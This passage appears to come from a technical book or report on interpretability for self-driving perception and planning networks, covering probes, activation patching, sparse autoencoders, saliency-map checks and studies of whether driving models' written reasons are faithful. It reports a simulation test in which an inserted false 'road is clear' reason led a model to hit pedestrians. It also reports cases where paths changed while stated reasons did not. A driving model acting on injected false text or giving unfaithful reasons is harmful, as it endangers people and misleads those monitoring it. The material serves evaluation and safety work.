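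The proportions depend heavily on the images. When a robot filmed household objects that someone turned in front of it, confusion between categories became the main cause of misses, with its share rising by 44 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 55 for RetinaNet. In images from robots exploring underground, the detectors treated the object as background in 83 to 95 percent of misses. A guard whose paddle covers half her chest also presents an unusual view of a person, so confusion may account for a larger share of missed guards than of misses in COCO. A developer would have to run the procedure on its own driving data to find out.

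Errors can also look as if they come from a different part of the detector. Miller and colleagues found that when a detector drew a badly placed box around the right object, most of the errors came from the class scores rather than the layers that position boxes. For example, a badly placed box could outscore a good one.

Their procedure never attributes an error to the backbone, because the backbone doesn't locate or classify objects. But if the backbone computes no useful features for a person behind a paddle, the detection head cannot classify her correctly, and the procedure will record a classification error. The researchers tried three backbones and found that the causes of error barely changed, which suggested to them that the backbone matters little. The three backbones had closely related designs, though, and the detectors were trained on the same images, so they may all have lacked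 the same features.

### Competing boxes and changing labels

Standard duplicate removal treats each category separately (*Soft-NMS*, 2017), so the guard's pedestrian box is compared only with other pedestrian boxes.

Suppose the guard is 1.9 metres tall, and the network proposes two boxes of the correct width. One covers everything except the lowest 0.4 metres and scores 0.75. The other covers only the top 0.9 metres and scores 0.80. The two boxes overlap by 0.9/1.5, or 0.60, so the filter keeps the one with the higher score and deletes the better fit. The remaining box overlaps the guard by only 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, so a test with the usual limit of 0.5 counts her as missed. The planner still receives a pedestrian detection, but a system that judges distance by assuming the bottom of the box touches the road would place her too far away.

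Raising the filter's threshold to 0.65 would save the better box but leave more duplicates. Lowering it would delete more boxes around real people. If two adults of equal height have boxes 0.8 metres wide with centres 0.25 metres apart, the boxes already overlap by 0.52, so a filter set to 0.5 keeps only one of them. Miller and colleagues attribute the loss of better-placed boxes to the class scores instead of the filter, because a better-placed box ought to have a higher score. An engineer could therefore also try to fix the problem through training.

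Either the network or the tracker can cause an object's label to change between frames, as happened before the Tempe crash. If the score difference for the guard's own box keeps crossing zero, the network is causing the change. If the scores for both boxes are steady but the tracker matches the guard's track to her own box in one frame and to the paddle's in the next, the tracker is causing it. An engineer can tell these two causes apart only if the log records which box the tracker matched in each frame.

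Averaging the score difference over several frames hides most flickering but delays corrections. Suppose the score difference for a distant guard is −1 at first, then +1 once the car is close enough for a clear view. With an average over the last ten frames, at 20 frames a second, the label changes 0.3 seconds late. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels four metres in that time.

### Probes

When the class scores themselves are wrong, the engineer has to look inside the network. A probe tests what information a layer contains. The engineer runs labelled images through the network, stores the activations h of one layer, and trains a simple classifier on them, usually of the same form as the network's own last layer:

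probe output = softmax(W·h + b)

Training changes the probe's weights W and b but not the network. The engineer then measures the probe's accuracy on images not used to train it, and repeats the procedure for other layers.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on the intermediate layers of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes were wrong 94 percent of the time after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers, 51 percent after the thirteenth and 31 percent after the last. The error fell at nearly every block, so the categories did not separate at any single point in this network.

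Everything in an image that distinguishes a pedestrian from a stop sign is already in the pixels, because each layer can only keep or lose the information the previous one passed on. Later layers make that information easier for a simple classifier to extract. The difference therefore "arises" at the layer where such a classifier can easily tell the two apart.

A probe can perform well on features that training did not produce. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small network for handwritten digits reduced probe error from 8 percent to 2 percent before any training, when the weights were still random. An engineer should therefore run the same probes on an untrained copy of the detector and compare the results. Early layers can also have millions of activations, enough for a probe to memorise its training images, so engineers usually average each feature over the image, or over the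 object's box in a detector.

In the following invented example, probes at four layers of a detector classify objects as pedestrians or stop signs. The test images contain equal numbers of both, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on images without crosswalks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 2 | 68% | 66% |
| 3 | 91% | 74% |
| 4 | 97% | 76% |

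On ordinary images, pedestrians and stop signs separate at layer three, where accuracy jumps by 23 points. On images without crosswalks, accuracy rises by only 8 points there, so about two thirds of the jump depends on context. An engineer who tested only ordinary images would probably conclude that layer three recognises people.

However, the shortcut might be in the probe rather than the network. If the engineer trained the probes on ordinary images, they may have learned to use the stripes as the easiest cue, even if layer three also contains good information about bodies. Training a second set of probes on images without crosswalks would test this. If the new probe reaches, say, 90 percent at layer three, the information about bodies is there and the first probe did not use it. If it stays near 74 percent, the layer probably lacks that information, at least in a form a simple classifier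 can read.

Neither result shows whether the detector's later layers use the stripes, the bodies, both, or something the probes did not test for.

### Names for units and directions

A probe tests for categories that the engineer chose beforehand. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead went through the units of a layer and looked for a concept to name each one after. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, from colours to whole objects. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and measured how much these places overlapped with each concept. They named the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap if that overlap exceeded 0.04.

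In the networks studied, most interpretable units in the first two layers detected colours and textures, while the fifth layer had more units that detected objects and parts of objects. The automatic names given to units were also less reliable in early layers. In a network trained to recognise places, people accepted the names of 37 percent of the interpretable units in the first layer and 71 percent in the fifth. What units detect also depends on the network's task. Hardesty (2017) reports in *Peering into neural networks* that a network trained to colour grey photographs devoted a large majority of its units to textures, so these findings may not carry over to a driving detector.

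A limit of 0.04 is so low that a unit can get a name even if most of its strong activations lie outside the named concept. In the fourth layer of the place network, the method named one unit "crosswalk", while a person who inspected it had called it "horizontal lines". A unit for horizontal lines would also respond to steps and shutters, but an engineer who trusted the automatic name would not think to test the detector on those.

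The concepts also need not match single units. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the fifth layer's activations, 80 percent fewer concepts had a matching unit, even though the network works exactly as before if the next step undoes the rotation. Single units were therefore more meaningful than random mixtures of units, but a network can hold the same information without any units that a person could name.

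*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) looks for directions instead, meaning particular combinations of units. The engineer collects images that contain a concept, such as crosswalks, and random images that don't, and trains a simple classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. Moving the activations a small step along v makes the image "more crosswalk" as far as that layer is concerned. If the layer is the last one before the class scores, the effect of such a step on the score difference is proportional to

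(w_ped − w_stop)·v

For the invented guard, the weight differences are 3.0 for body parts, −3.5 for the octagon and 1.0 for the stripes. A vector that contains only stripes, (0, 0, 1), gives an effect of 1.0. If most of the engineer's crosswalk photographs also contain people and the random ones do not, the vector might instead be (0.6, 0, 0.8), which gives an effect of 3.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.6. The engineer would then overestimate the influence of the stripes by a factor of 2.6, because the "crosswalk" direction partly represents pedestrians. The example photographs therefore need the same care as the test scenes in the previous section, with equal numbers of people in both groups.

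Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one of the layers that rescale a network's activations with a concept whitening module, which also removes correlations between activations and aligns each chosen concept with one axis. The altered network was about as accurate as the original. By replacing a different layer each time, the researchers could follow a concept through the network. According to Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*, a photograph of an orange sunset strongly activated the "bed" axis in early layers, apparently because of its warm colours. In later layers, the "airplane" axis became more active, perhaps because of the sky.

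The picture contained no bed, so the early axis measured colour more than beds. An early axis for "stop sign" might likewise respond to a red coat. Crosswalks and pedestrians often appear together in street scenes, but the module forces their axes to be uncorrelated, so at least one axis would have to represent its concept somewhat inaccurately. The method also requires further training, and what engineers learn from the altered network may not hold for the version already in the cars.

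### Activation patching

To find out whether the output depends on a feature, engineers have to change the feature inside the network. The simplest change is to switch a unit off. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, switching off one unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some categories lost more accuracy than others. An engineer who looked only at a detector's overall accuracy could therefore easily overlook a unit the detector needs to recognize guards. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reported the reverse test for the category "ski resort", where accuracy stayed high when the researchers kept only the 20 most important of the 512 units in a late layer.

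Activation patching is more specific. It needs two versions of a scene that differ in one respect, such as the guard with and without the crosswalk:

1. Run both images through the network and store the activations.
2. Run the edited image again, but replace some of its activations in one layer with those from the original.
3. Compute the rest of the network as usual and record the score difference d.

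The effect is easiest to interpret as a share of the total change:

share restored = (d_patched − d_edited) / (d_original − d_edited)

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same two differences and defines d as the correct answer's score minus an incorrect answer's score, before conversion. Its second version of the image, however, is the original with so much noise added that the model can only guess, so the comparison shows which layers carry visual information of any kind. To trace one cue, engineers should remove only that cue.

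For the invented guard, d was −0.10 with the stripes and −1.00 without them. Suppose the engineer restores layer three's activations at the positions of the stripes and d rises to −0.25. That recovers 0.75/0.90, or 83 percent, of the change, so most of the stripes' influence passes through layer three at those positions. If d rises only to −0.95, the share is 6 percent, and most of the influence takes another route. Earlier layers may already have mixed the stripes into the activations at the guard's own position, so the engineer should patch those next.

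When everything in a network passes through one layer, a patch to that layer is informative if it covers only some of the positions or units. Replacing the whole layer would make the rest of the computation repeat the run that supplied the replacement values.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probes and patching in a 12-layer transformer that counts squares and rectangles in simple images. The network divides each image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus one summary list from which it computes its answer. The researchers removed a shape from an image, then copied activations between the original and edited versions.

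| Part of the network | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with a shape, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patches with a shape, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Summary list, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Summary list, final layers | Yes | Yes |

An engineer with only the probe results would have been wrong about both the final and the middle layers. The patches in the final layers contained the count, but the network no longer used it. The patches in the middle layers contained too little information for an accurate probe, but they still influenced the answer, even though they didn't carry a reliable count. In one test, patching a rectangle from an image with three shapes into an image with only that rectangle raised the answer from one to two, but never to three.

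Part of this result follows from the design, because the network computes its answer from the summary list alone, so information in the patches can't affect the answer after the last layer. Most detectors compute their class scores from activations at particular positions in the image, so they could show a different pattern. The images were also synthetic, with every shape aligned to the patches. The experiment shows that a network can contain information it doesn't use, but the layers where this happens in a driving detector still have to be measured.

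A patching test can also miss an effect if the engineer replaces activations in the wrong place. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on 100 examples each. Replacing activations only at the last position in the sequence, the usual choice for language models, left 90 to 98 percent of the answers unchanged. Replacing them across the whole sequence had a much larger effect, and nearly all of it came from the image positions. Patching the text positions alone changed at most 2 percent of the answers.

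*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that testing every position takes a lot of computation, because each measurement requires another run of the network. With four layers of 20 by 20 positions, a single pair of images needs 1,600 runs. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by using gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once, then patching only the most promising candidates.

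### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

Many units respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks store more features than they have units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that converts the activations x of one layer into a list of features z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·x)), x ≈ W_dec·z

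TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Engineers then look at the images that activate each feature most and try to name it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these features as hypotheses that need testing in controlled experiments.

In 2026, two research teams applied this method to end-to-end driving models, which have few interfaces to inspect.

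Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined GTRS, a model that rates possible paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They inserted an autoencoder with 256 features just before the ratings, then used the gradient shortcut followed by patching to connect features with criteria. One feature that was active when a car was close ahead also influenced the traffic-light rating. Cars often queue at traffic lights, so the model had apparently learned to use the car ahead as a cue for the light. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the crosswalk under a pedestrian, and the researchers located it in the last stage before the ratings.

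The researchers also switched off three features that influenced several ratings, one of them for the worse. The model's overall driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The researchers chose these features for their influence and did not say what they represented, so the experiment locates a problem without explaining it. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, which means the features lacked some of the information the model used, and the findings describe a slightly altered model. In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera's images changed none of the features. Engineers could have found this fault by comparing the model's outputs with and without those images.

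*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) examines a planner that the researchers trained on Waymo's public dataset. The planner receives one front camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. To see what the features in its last block depended on, the researchers combined 9,000 images with different routes and motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in these features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 percent. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the car's motion.

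They then used an image editor to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Next, they amplified each of the most responsive features directly and measured the effect on planned braking. The direction matched in 61 percent of cases, against about 50 percent by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3 percent of the variation in the other. The researchers describe the agreement as consistently positive but moderate. It seems weak for identifying the cause of braking from the features, and it fits Huang and Chang's finding that a feature can respond to something in the image without much effect on the output.

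If a planner has no class scores, a reasonable substitute for the score difference would be to compare the features that change when a pedestrian is added with those that change when a stop sign is added. The engineer would still have to amplify or patch those features to find out which ones affect the car's path.

Neither team tested a production car. GTRS and iPad are research models, and Gagvani and colleagues evaluated their planner only on recorded drives, where its decisions could not change what happened next. Motzkus works for AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier, but the paper reports no use in a product. Developers may well apply such methods to their own networks without publishing the results.

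## Checking that an explanation is true

A false explanation can look more convincing than a true one. In the invented crossing-guard example, the crosswalk stripes affected the score difference half as much as the guard's body did, so a faithful map would mark them half as strongly. A map that traced the guard's outline and left the road blank would look more sensible, because people also recognise a guard by her body. An engineer who compared the two maps by eye would probably choose the false one and conclude that the network did not use the crosswalk as a shortcut.

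Engineers therefore need checks that don't depend on whether an explanation looks sensible. They should start with the checks that take the least time and effort, which can rule out an explanation method before anyone retrains a network or recruits volunteers.

### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when an engineer destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and comparing the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative values as it works back through the network, stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the early layers. These maps look sharp largely because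 they trace edges in the picture, which simple software can do without a trained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that some of the failures on this check came from the tasks in the experiment rather than from the saliency methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so even a good map should change only to a limited extent.

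The guard's numbers illustrate this objection. Suppose random weights change the weight differences for the body, octagon and stripes from 3.0, −3.5 and 1.0 to −1.2, 0.4 and 2.1. The contributions become −0.72, +0.32 and +1.89, so the stripes now matter most. But the map still marks the same three places, because the activations there have not changed. An engineer who compared only the marked places would fail a method that had responded correctly, so the engineer should also compare the signs and sizes of the contributions.

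The check can rule out an explanation method if its map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized. Passing proves little, because a map of pure noise would also change. With a detector, the engineer also has to set the guard's bounding box by hand, because a network with random weights will not find her.

An equally easy check is to compare a method's maps for two categories. Dong, Jiang and colleagues did this in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026) with networks that inspect industrial parts for surface defects. In their examples, the Grad-CAM maps for "defect" and "no defect" marked roughly opposite areas, while those from another method, FullGrad, were nearly identical. They suggest this is because FullGrad includes early layers, which do not yet separate the categories. A method that produces the same map for "pedestrian" and "stop sign" cannot explain why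 the network chose one label over the other, even if the map accurately marks what the network responds to.

Dong and colleagues used this disagreement between the two methods to detect missed defects. On one dataset, this caught 10 of 19 misses and wrongly flagged 64 of 887 sound parts. Flagging outputs with low confidence caught only 2 misses. A stronger version, which first altered the images to exaggerate any defect, caught 17 but flagged more than half of the sound parts. A car that treated half of all empty stretches of road as suspicious would be unusable, but the first version might help engineers choose which recordings to review.

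### Deleting the marked pixels

The next check tests whether the marked pixels affect the network's score. The engineer deletes them in order, starting with the most strongly marked, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster than when the engineer deletes the same number of pixels at random.

Deleting evidence should raise or lower the score difference, depending on which label the evidence supports. For example, deleting the guard's paddle raises the difference, and deleting the stripes lowers it. The engineer should therefore delete the evidence for each label separately and check that the difference moves in the direction the map predicts.

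As with masking, deleting the pixels an explanation marks as important is an imperfect test, because the network may also react to the edit itself. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) addressed this by deleting the marked pixels from the training images as well and retraining the network. Several popular methods then did no better than marking pixels at random. But retraining produces a new network, so the result is weaker evidence about the one already in the car.

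Florez-Zela's audit of pedestrian maps from the PIE and JAAD datasets, mentioned earlier, shows how a deletion test can mislead even when the engineer runs it carefully. Florez-Zela began with 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each dataset, and the YOLOv8s detector found 4,386 of them in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. He divided each dataset's detections into thirds by confidence, fixing the boundaries before he made any maps, and drew 100 pedestrians from each third, for a total of 300 per dataset.

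He measured the strength of a detection by multiplying the confidence of each remaining person box by its overlap with the original box and taking the highest result. The area under the curve described earlier is the average strength during the deletion, and lower is better. The table gives the results for D-RISE, the masking method. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Dataset and confidence | Strength before deletion | Average strength during deletion | Share of strength remaining |
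|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.58 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.74 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.23 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.43 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.74 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

The raw measure in the third column rises by a factor of 2.4 in PIE and 4.1 in JAAD from low to high confidence. Most of that increase disappears in the last column, which adjusts for the higher starting values of strong detections. A developer who used the raw measure to compare maps of clearly visible pedestrians with maps of barely visible ones would mostly be measuring visibility.

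Dividing by the initial strength is only a rough remedy. If a detection starts at 0.02 and one odd deletion raises it to 0.03, the share jumps to 150 percent. Florez-Zela found the divided measure unstable for weak detections, so he relied on the comparison described earlier, which matched detections by their strength in the cropped image. Confidence in the full image would have been a poor substitute, since it barely correlated with the deletion measure among the least confident detections.

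A gap remained between PIE and JAAD after matching, and its cause is unclear. Pedestrians in the two datasets may differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden, but the groups were too small to test this.

The audit also compared D-RISE with EigenCAM, which runs the network once and shows the strongest pattern in one layer's activations, regardless of category. The average strength during deletion was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM, so D-RISE did far better. However, D-RISE had an advantage because, like the deletion test, it hides parts of the crop and records the detection strength. EigenCAM's results also rose with initial strength, with a correlation of 0.74, so this dependence probably comes from the deletion measure rather than from D-RISE.

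This study has one author and examines one detector, and it covers only pedestrians the detector found. It excludes the 27 percent of pedestrians in PIE and 21 percent in JAAD that the detector missed, although a safety engineer would most want to explain those misses.

### Planting a shortcut

In a deletion test, nobody knows what the correct map would have looked like. A planted shortcut, like the coloured dots that Petsiuk and colleagues added to fire hydrants, gives the engineer a known answer. For the crossing guard, the test might run as follows:

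1. Add a small yellow square to most training images that contain a guard, and to no others. Train a network on them.
2. Train a second network on images in which the square appears at random, so that it predicts nothing.
3. Erase the square from test images. The guard's scores should change in the first network and stay almost the same in the second.
4. Give the maps for both networks to engineers who do not know about the square, and ask what each network relies on.

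Step 3 confirms that the first network learned the shortcut. Without this step, a map that doesn't highlight the square could mean either that the map is wrong or that the network didn't use the square.

The people in step 4 must not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested saliency maps, concept-based methods and methods that point to influential training images on networks trained to rely demonstrably on planted cues. The methods were ineffective at revealing a cue that the user did not know in advance, particularly if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A saliency map has no obvious way to mark a blur that covers half the picture, though it can mark a yellow square.

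They also found that saliency methods could indicate reliance on a planted cue when the network did not use it. The test includes the second network to measure how often this happens. As an invented example, suppose engineers using one method report the shortcut in 18 of 20 networks that have it and in 12 of 20 that do not. If one real network in ten has such a shortcut, the engineers would flag about 63 of every 100 networks, 9 of them correctly.

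Despite these results, maps may still be useful for checking a cue that an engineer already suspects. The crosswalk is visible in a definite part of the image, so the engineer can erase it to confirm whether the network relies on it. For unsuspected cues, maps that show no shortcut are weak evidence that none exists. A team would do better to film guards in many places and look for unexplained differences in the scores.

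### Asking people to predict the output

An explanation should also help people predict what the network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues had 1,150 participants study a classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predict its answers for new pictures. The maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, but not on a harder set of everyday photographs where it made mistakes.

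The husky result is probably the best defense of these methods. The classifier relied on the background, a shortcut like the crosswalk, and people who saw the maps understood the classifier better. But the photographs show that this benefit can be narrow.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), participants estimated people's ages from photographs with help from a network. Seeing the network's estimate made them more accurate, but adding a saliency map did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust in the network, whether the map was real or random. If people respond to a random map much as they do to a real one, their satisfaction with an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

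In a prediction test for the crossing guard, about half of the scenes should be ones that the network gets wrong. If the network labels 95 of 100 ordinary scenes correctly, a volunteer who names whatever is in the picture will predict 95 of its answers without understanding anything about the network. For the same reason, a control group should predict the network's answers for the same scenes without seeing the maps.

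### Reasons in words

Driving models that write out their reasons can mislead in the same way, and a fluent sentence is even easier to believe than a map. Most of the recent tests have used Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA vision-language-action models that write a sentence such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking" and then produce a path.

Alpamayo writes a sentence giving its driving decision and the reasons for it, but its design does not force the path to follow from that sentence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how every layer of the path generator draws on stored activations from the images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the sentence, so the path can depend on the images directly. The developers tried to link the path to the sentence through the training data. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), each training sentence states a driving decision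 and only the factors that motivated it. This trains the model to write relevant reasons, but the path may still not depend on them.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that if a model's text really determines its action, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, whatever the images would otherwise have led it to do. They also show that checking whether the scene, the text and the path fit together can expose an unfaithful reason but cannot prove that a reason is faithful, because a model could compute its path without the text and still write something that fits. In 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after a further round of training. The later version often planned better paths even where an annotator judged its reasons to be no better or worse.

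#### Disturbing the images

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a driving model's stated reason changes when its planned path does. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving clips, first unaltered and then with each of eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. In 5,443 of the 15,968 disturbed runs, the stated reason differed from the original by at least one word. The planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average in those runs, compared with 4.1 metres in runs where the reason stayed the same.

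The metres are easy to misread. The path has 64 points, and if d_t is the distance between the two paths at point t, the study defines the deviation as

deviation = √(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_64²)

If the gap were the same at every point, the deviation would be eight times that gap. A deviation of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The researchers count any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to leave several lanes at highway speed, but by their formula 5 metres corresponds to a typical gap of only 0.6 metres. The deviations for changed and unchanged sentences still differ by a factor of about five.

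A change in the sentence explaining the model's path flagged 65 percent of the deviations above 5 metres, with false alarms in 10 percent of the other runs. In the remaining 35 percent of large deviations, the sentence stayed exactly the same even though the path changed. The signal worked best under light noise, flagging 79 percent of large deviations. Under the heaviest noise it flagged 63 percent, and false alarms rose to 27 percent. The model's expressed confidence was just as high when the images were badly degraded. A car on the road could not use this signal directly, because it has no undisturbed copy of the scene for comparison.

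Noise can change the sentence and the path separately, so the two may change together without either affecting the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept this and call the link correlational. They also ran the model without its reasons by limiting its text to a single token (a word or part of one). Its average error against the path actually driven rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The error may have risen because the model lost useful reasoning, or only because it lost the extra computation that comes with writing a sentence.

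Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested Alpamayo-R1 by blurring the front camera's image and covering a tenth of it. In 221 of 265 runs, both the model's stated reason and its path changed, which they classify as faithful. In 38, only the path changed. The 221 runs probably overstate the model's faithfulness, because its reasons also changed in 88 of 100 undisturbed scenes when the researchers changed only the random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices. Some of the new reasons may therefore have had nothing to do with the blur. The 38 runs are more informative, because anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the change of path.

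The study also reports 94 scenes with "missed pedestrians", meaning that the text did not mention a pedestrian who was within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to the side. This would include someone on the pavement behind the car. The developers trained Alpamayo-R1 to name only the factors behind its decision, so leaving such a person out may be correct.

#### Replacing the reason

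A more direct test replaces the model's written reason and keeps the images the same. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in a simulator, with scenes that included pedestrians and stop signs. They first checked that reinserting a model's own text changed nothing.

The ORION model looked the most faithful at first, because its text and speed agreed in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the scene and distance. But when the researchers inserted a text that made it plan a slower path, shuffling the words had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION's text and path apparently agreed because both responded to the same images.

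Alpamayo-1.5 gave the opposite result. Close to a crossing pedestrian, its text and speed agreed only 47 percent of the time, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had almost stopped. But its text did influence its path: on an empty road, a false reason about a pedestrian left the car 14.9 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. An engineer who ranked the two models by how well their text matched their driving would have wrongly trusted the other model more.

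Such influence is dangerous when the text is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in a simulated road and repeatedly inserted a statement that the road was clear. With this false text, Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped when the false text was absent. It also stopped for a car that blocked the lane, regardless of the text. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so it may have recognised simulated ones less well and relied more on the text than it would on a real road.

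In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on recorded drives. They isolated the effect of changing the text's meaning by subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14 to 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, the average was about 3 percent, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots had an effect of about 16 percent. These two models seem to need some text in that position, but its meaning seems to have little effect. The two studies therefore broadly agree, even though Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo-1.5's reasons strongly causal and Manalu and colleagues call the link weak.

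Manalu and colleagues also erased the object given as the reason in a model's explanation. The new text never described the erased object as still present, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. Even in unaltered scenes, when the text from Alpamayo-1.5 described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. This count may exaggerate the problem, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further right. Mayumu and colleagues, using a different measure, found that small sideways moves always matched the text and that the match was weakest for stopping.

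When the planned path doesn't account for a hazard, these tests don't show whether the model failed to detect the hazard or detected it but didn't use that information, a limitation *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) notes in earlier work. To find out, engineers would have to use a probe to check whether the activations encode the hazard, then patch those activations to see whether the path changes.

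For a model that writes "Stop for the crossing guard", an engineer could run the following tests in simulation.

| Change | Expected result if the stated reason controls the path |
|---|---|
| Reword the sentence without changing its meaning | The car still waits for the guard |
| Write "Stop for the stop sign" instead | The car stops briefly, then tries to drive on |
| Erase the guard and the paddle from the images | The sentence no longer mentions a guard, and the car does not wait |
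| Leave the images alone and write "The road is clear" | The car tries to drive on |

The developer should not want the results expected in the second and fourth rows. If the car drives towards a visible guard because of a sentence, the stated reason does control the path, but the car needs a separate safeguard for when the model writes the wrong reason.

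## Using explanations to correct what engineers and drivers believe

Alpamayo's path need not follow from its written reason, but the planner in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) has to use its own explanation. The planner, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), computes a value for each of a set of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and chooses between possible paths using only these values. The researchers, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, installed it in a real car and observed whether its explanations changed what the safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over, believed about the car. *Nature* published the work in September 2026, with different user studies from those in the 2024 preprint.

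CW-Net explains the planner, not the perception network. The planner receives a list of objects that perception has already labelled, so if perception has labelled a crossing guard a stop sign, CW-Net can at most show that the planner treated the scene as having a stop sign.

### A planner that chooses through named concepts

Motional's original planner works in four steps:

1. A generator proposes several candidate paths for the current scene.
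2. An encoder combines each path with the scene and computes a list of activations, z_i for path i.
3. A reward layer R turns these activations into a score, r_i = R(z_i), which is higher the more the path resembles human driving.
4. The car follows the path with the highest score.

The researchers trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. To build CW-Net, they removed the reward layer and put two new parts in its place, a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′:

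c_i = C(z_i), r′_i = R′(c_i)

Here c_i is the list of concept values for path i. The researchers left the rest of the planner unchanged and trained the two new parts together. The classifier learned to match human labels for the type of scene, and the reward layer learned to pick the path the original planner would pick.

Engineers call this design a concept bottleneck because all the information the last layer uses has to pass through a few named values. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, 2024) had already used one to predict control commands from driving scenes. Unlike a probe, the concept classifier is part of the planner's computation.

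The change barely affected driving performance. In simulated scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, CW-Net and the original planner differed by less than 1 percent on 19 of 21 measures, and CW-Net was slightly better on the other two. However, the original planner was not especially good. When starting from a standstill, it scored only about 0.80 out of 1 for avoiding at-fault collisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who co-wrote the study and works at Motional, calls it an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which gave the researchers something to explain.

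### Three stops on a test track

The researchers tested the car on a closed course and a private lot. A screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept values as percentages. In three situations, the car stopped and the driver was wrong about why.

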